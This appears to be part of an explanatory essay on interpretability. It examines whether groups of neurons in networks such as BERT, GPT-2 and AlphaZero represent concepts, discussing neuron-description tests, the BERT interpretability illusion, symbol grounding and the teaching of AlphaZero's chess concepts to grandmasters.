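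On average, 64% of the words that fit a neuron's description activated the neuron, and 50% of the words that activated it fit the description. A neuron for "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and one for "color-related words" responded to "violet" and "pink" but not "magenta". The researchers counted any activation above zero, so some of the unexpected responses may have been weak ones that the descriptions were not meant to cover.

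The high scores were misleading because OpenAI's measure used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in 0.1% of passages, the chance that at least one of five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never affect the score. Huang and colleagues' test can catch such a mistake because it draws words from those that fit the description, including "2001".

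Failing this test is a reason to doubt the name before doubting that there is a concept. The neuron for colours may represent a narrower class that GPT-4 did not identify. Some names are also too vague to test clearly. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

Using a group of neurons does not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect each described concept from 16 neurons with similar descriptions. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages above into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.73. A classifier using 16 random neurons from one layer scored 0.69. Being able to read a concept from a group of neurons is therefore very weak evidence that the group represents it.

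### The same group with other data

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a single dataset can be misleading about what a neuron represents. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the language model BERT and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia dataset began with dates and described events. In those from novels, people took out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

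Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random mixtures of neurons seemed just as meaningful as single neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to annotator error, but mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region of that space, so the same neuron responds most strongly to different sentences in each. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten sentences that activate a neuron most will often have something in common, whatever the neuron represents.

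Some patterns hold only within one dataset. For 27.0% of the word–neuron pairs tested in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. In one Wikipedia dataset, the figure was 22.7%. Only 5.9% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in both datasets. That is still about twice the share expected if the two datasets were unrelated, so some patterns are more general.

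The "neurons" in this study were the individual numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, which mixes earlier activations together. Arora and colleagues found that MLP activations are much better units than such mixtures, so the illusion may be less severe for them. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives another reason for optimism because it studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and such neurons are more likely to behave consistently in different texts. The prompts that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text. But two parts provide little variety, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

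A community of neurons that disappears when the data changes may reflect the data rather than the network. However, a rare concept can also disappear because the new data contains too few examples of it.

If a community doesn't reappear in a new training run, that is a less serious reason to doubt that it is a concept. The same neuron can play different roles in different runs, so researchers have to compare communities by what they respond to and what they do. If they find no similar community, the original may be a quirk of how training started, a problem that Barez and colleagues list among the failures of sparse autoencoders. But it could still be a concept, because one network can have a concept that another lacks, just as one person can.

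### Present but unused

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree does not use them to represent it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to distinguish carrying information from representing, which also requires later operations to depend on what the state is about. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, likewise requires that the system use the information to perform its task. This requirement matters because a claim about representation is supposed to explain behaviour, and information does not explain a network's behaviour if the network would do just as well without it.

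Huang and colleagues tested whether a model uses particular neurons to represent a concept by swapping their activations between prompts. If a group of neurons represents the year, then replacing its activations on "The year after 2023 is" with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". They tried this with numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. Choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions generally worked no better than choosing them at random, with some success only for numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words worked far better, so the poor results probably came more from the descriptions than from the neurons.

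They found no task in which swapping a single neuron reliably had the intended effect. Redundancy could explain this, since other copies would still carry the original year. A researcher should therefore switch off or swap the whole community before concluding that the network does not use it.

One can strengthen a concept instead of removing it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They took known strategies, found a vector for each, and moved the network's activations slightly towards it. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles that required that strategy. The vectors that best separated positions with the strategy from positions without it helped most.

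### New combinations

A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no symbol for "furnace" that could appear in another rule. Harnad uses this example to argue that a part of a system cannot be a symbol in isolation, because symbols must combine with other symbols according to rules. The argument supports testing a community in combinations that the researcher did not use to find it. If a community represents China, replacing it with the one for Nigeria should change answers about rivers and languages as well as capitals.

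A community that works only in questions about capitals may represent "country whose capital someone is asking about". That could still be a concept, but a reasoner that treated it as the symbol "China" would draw wrong conclusions on other questions. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, composition and rule-governed inference are symptoms of representation, not requirements for it. On that view, this test determines whether a concept can serve as a symbol, and only the other four determine whether it is a concept at all.

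### Room for error

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may be false. Smoke, for example, is a sign of fire but cannot be mistaken about it. If a horse community responds to a cow in fog, we would like to say that the network mistook the cow for a horse, but we could also say that the community represents "horse or cow in fog" and made no mistake. Without some standard of error, any response can count as part of what the community represents.

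Harding bases the standard on the network's task. Suppose BERT has to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". It may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to represent the word as a noun should make BERT accept the sentence. If BERT still rejects it, that explanation is probably wrong.

This test also helps to locate a mistake. In the study of images wrongly classified as bees, the group of neurons for petals responded to real petals. The error was in how the network used that concept to classify the image, so retraining the network to recognise petals better would not have helped.

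Philosophers disagree about whether error belongs among the criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. It also argues that tying representation to one task makes the claims less general. But anyone who says that a network misapplied a concept needs a way to tell error from correct use. If nothing could count as an error, saying that a community "represents" horses adds nothing to saying that it correlates with them. The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* says that most interpretability research does not deal with this problem.

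### Concepts overlap and nest

Concepts can overlap, since a dog is an animal and may also be a pet. The overlap can be partial, as with pets and mammals, because goldfish are not mammals and whales are not pets. Standard community-finding algorithms divide neurons into groups that do not overlap, so they may be unable to reproduce such relations.

Overlapping concepts do not always need overlapping groups, because a network could have separate neurons for "dog" and "animal", and a picture of a dog would activate both. But then the graph may merge them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pictures show an animal, that 60 of those show a dog, and that one neuron detects each perfectly. Their correlation is

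(0.06 − 0.3 × 0.06) / √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 0.39,

enough for an edge in the graphs that Horta and colleagues built. An algorithm could put both neurons in one community, although they represent different concepts.

If concepts share neurons, running the algorithm at several resolutions can recover some nesting, such as a group for dogs inside a larger group for animals. This works less well for categories that overlap without one containing the other. If "pet" and "mammal" overlap in this way because they share the neurons for dogs, no strict hierarchy can contain both groups. The lattices of Hirth and Hanika can, since they allow the same object to belong to several formal concepts. A community that mixes "pet" with half of "mammal" may therefore reflect the partition more than the network.

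### Where a symbol gets its meaning

A researcher might use an ontology to label a community that passes all five tests "horse". This would still leave open whether the network uses the community to represent horses or only the researcher interprets it that way.

Harnad raised a version of this problem, known as the symbol grounding problem, in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. A program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. Its symbols mean something to its users, but that meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

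In Harnad's proposed solution, a system forms copies of its sensory input, learns the features that reliably separate horses from everything else, and attaches a name to them. It can then define new symbols from grounded ones, for example a zebra as a horse with stripes. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features. A horse community in an image classifier comes close to this, and an ontology could supply the definitions. But he did not want a separate symbolic module. He wanted the features to constrain how the system uses its symbols, whereas an ontology attached after training works the same way whatever the neurons respond to.

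Language models that learn only from text lack this kind of contact with horses. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding through the senses and action from indirect grounding through words. Researchers disagree about how far Harnad's original grounding problem applies to networks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad aimed it only at symbolic AI, while *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several authors have extended it to other kinds of representation. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) rejects the problem as ill-posed because it adopts the assumptions of the physical symbol system hypothesis.

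A rival view is that having a concept is having an ability. Someone has the concept of a horse if they can recognise horses, tell them from donkeys and draw sensible conclusions about them. The concept needs nothing more to have its meaning. But abilities belong to the whole network, so on this view no community is a concept. A community is at most part of what gives the network the ability, as the eyes are part of what lets a person read.

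The two views can therefore lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. If a language model reasons well about horses but has only read about them, it may have the concept according to the ability view, whereas Harnad would ask how its words connect to horses. The two views agree on most of the experiments, because Harnad also starts from what people can do, such as identifying and describing things. The definition of a concept by what a system uses is closer to the ability view. With this definition, a researcher can test a community without first settling whether the network understands anything, but passing the tests does not settle that question.

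### Concepts that nobody has named

AlphaZero's network contains many concepts that chess players know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict these concepts accurately from the network's activations, although the network was never trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that players do not have and tried to teach them to people without naming them.

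AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the best continuation with poorer ones and looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations in the better and poorer continuations. A vector that meets this condition may represent something that the better plan increases.

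Two filters then reduced the set of candidate vectors. The first kept a vector only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of them. The second removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's own games did not describe them better than activations from human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles for three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the puzzles had in common. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

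In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further to attack, which provoked a pawn advance, and then brought it back to the same square. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only roughly, as using tactics against weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims.

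The study is small, and it counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern of gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice the error. A bigger problem is that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. When the weaker version of AlphaZero was trained on a concept, it also improved on unrelated positions. Testing the grandmasters on concepts they had not studied would have helped distinguish this general learning from learning the concepts themselves.

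According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* also finds it hard to judge how complete the grandmasters' understanding was, and notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. But the experiment gives some reason to think people can learn a network's concept from examples before they have a word for it. A community of neurons should not be rejected as a concept merely because it fits no entry in an ontology. Researchers can still check whether an unnamed community returns with new data, affects the network's choices and works in new combinations.

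These concepts were directions in AlphaZero's activation space, not communities from a graph. The researchers showed by intervention that the network used the vectors for known strategies, but the evidence for the unnamed ones came mainly from teaching.

### When a looser match is enough

Few communities have passed all five tests, but someone who wants to fix a network may not need one that has. Huang and colleagues accept that even GPT-4's faulty descriptions can help people explore hypotheses. The description only has to suggest where to look, since the person can then check.

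Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 10,000 photographs because it relies on petals. A group of neurons roughly named "petals" is strongly active on 200 photographs, including 80 of the mislabeled ones. A developer who checks those 200 will find most of the mistakes after looking at 2% of the collection, so for this purpose it hardly matters if the group also responds to pink curtains.

The same group would be a bad premise for a rule, since "If the group is active, the label is wrong because of petals" would be false 60% of the time. Switching the group off might also damage the network's ability to recognise curtains. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research. A loose match is most likely to cause false confidence when the group is inactive. In the example, 20 of the 100 mistakes occur without strong activity in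 the group, so a developer who saw no activity could not conclude that the problem was gone.
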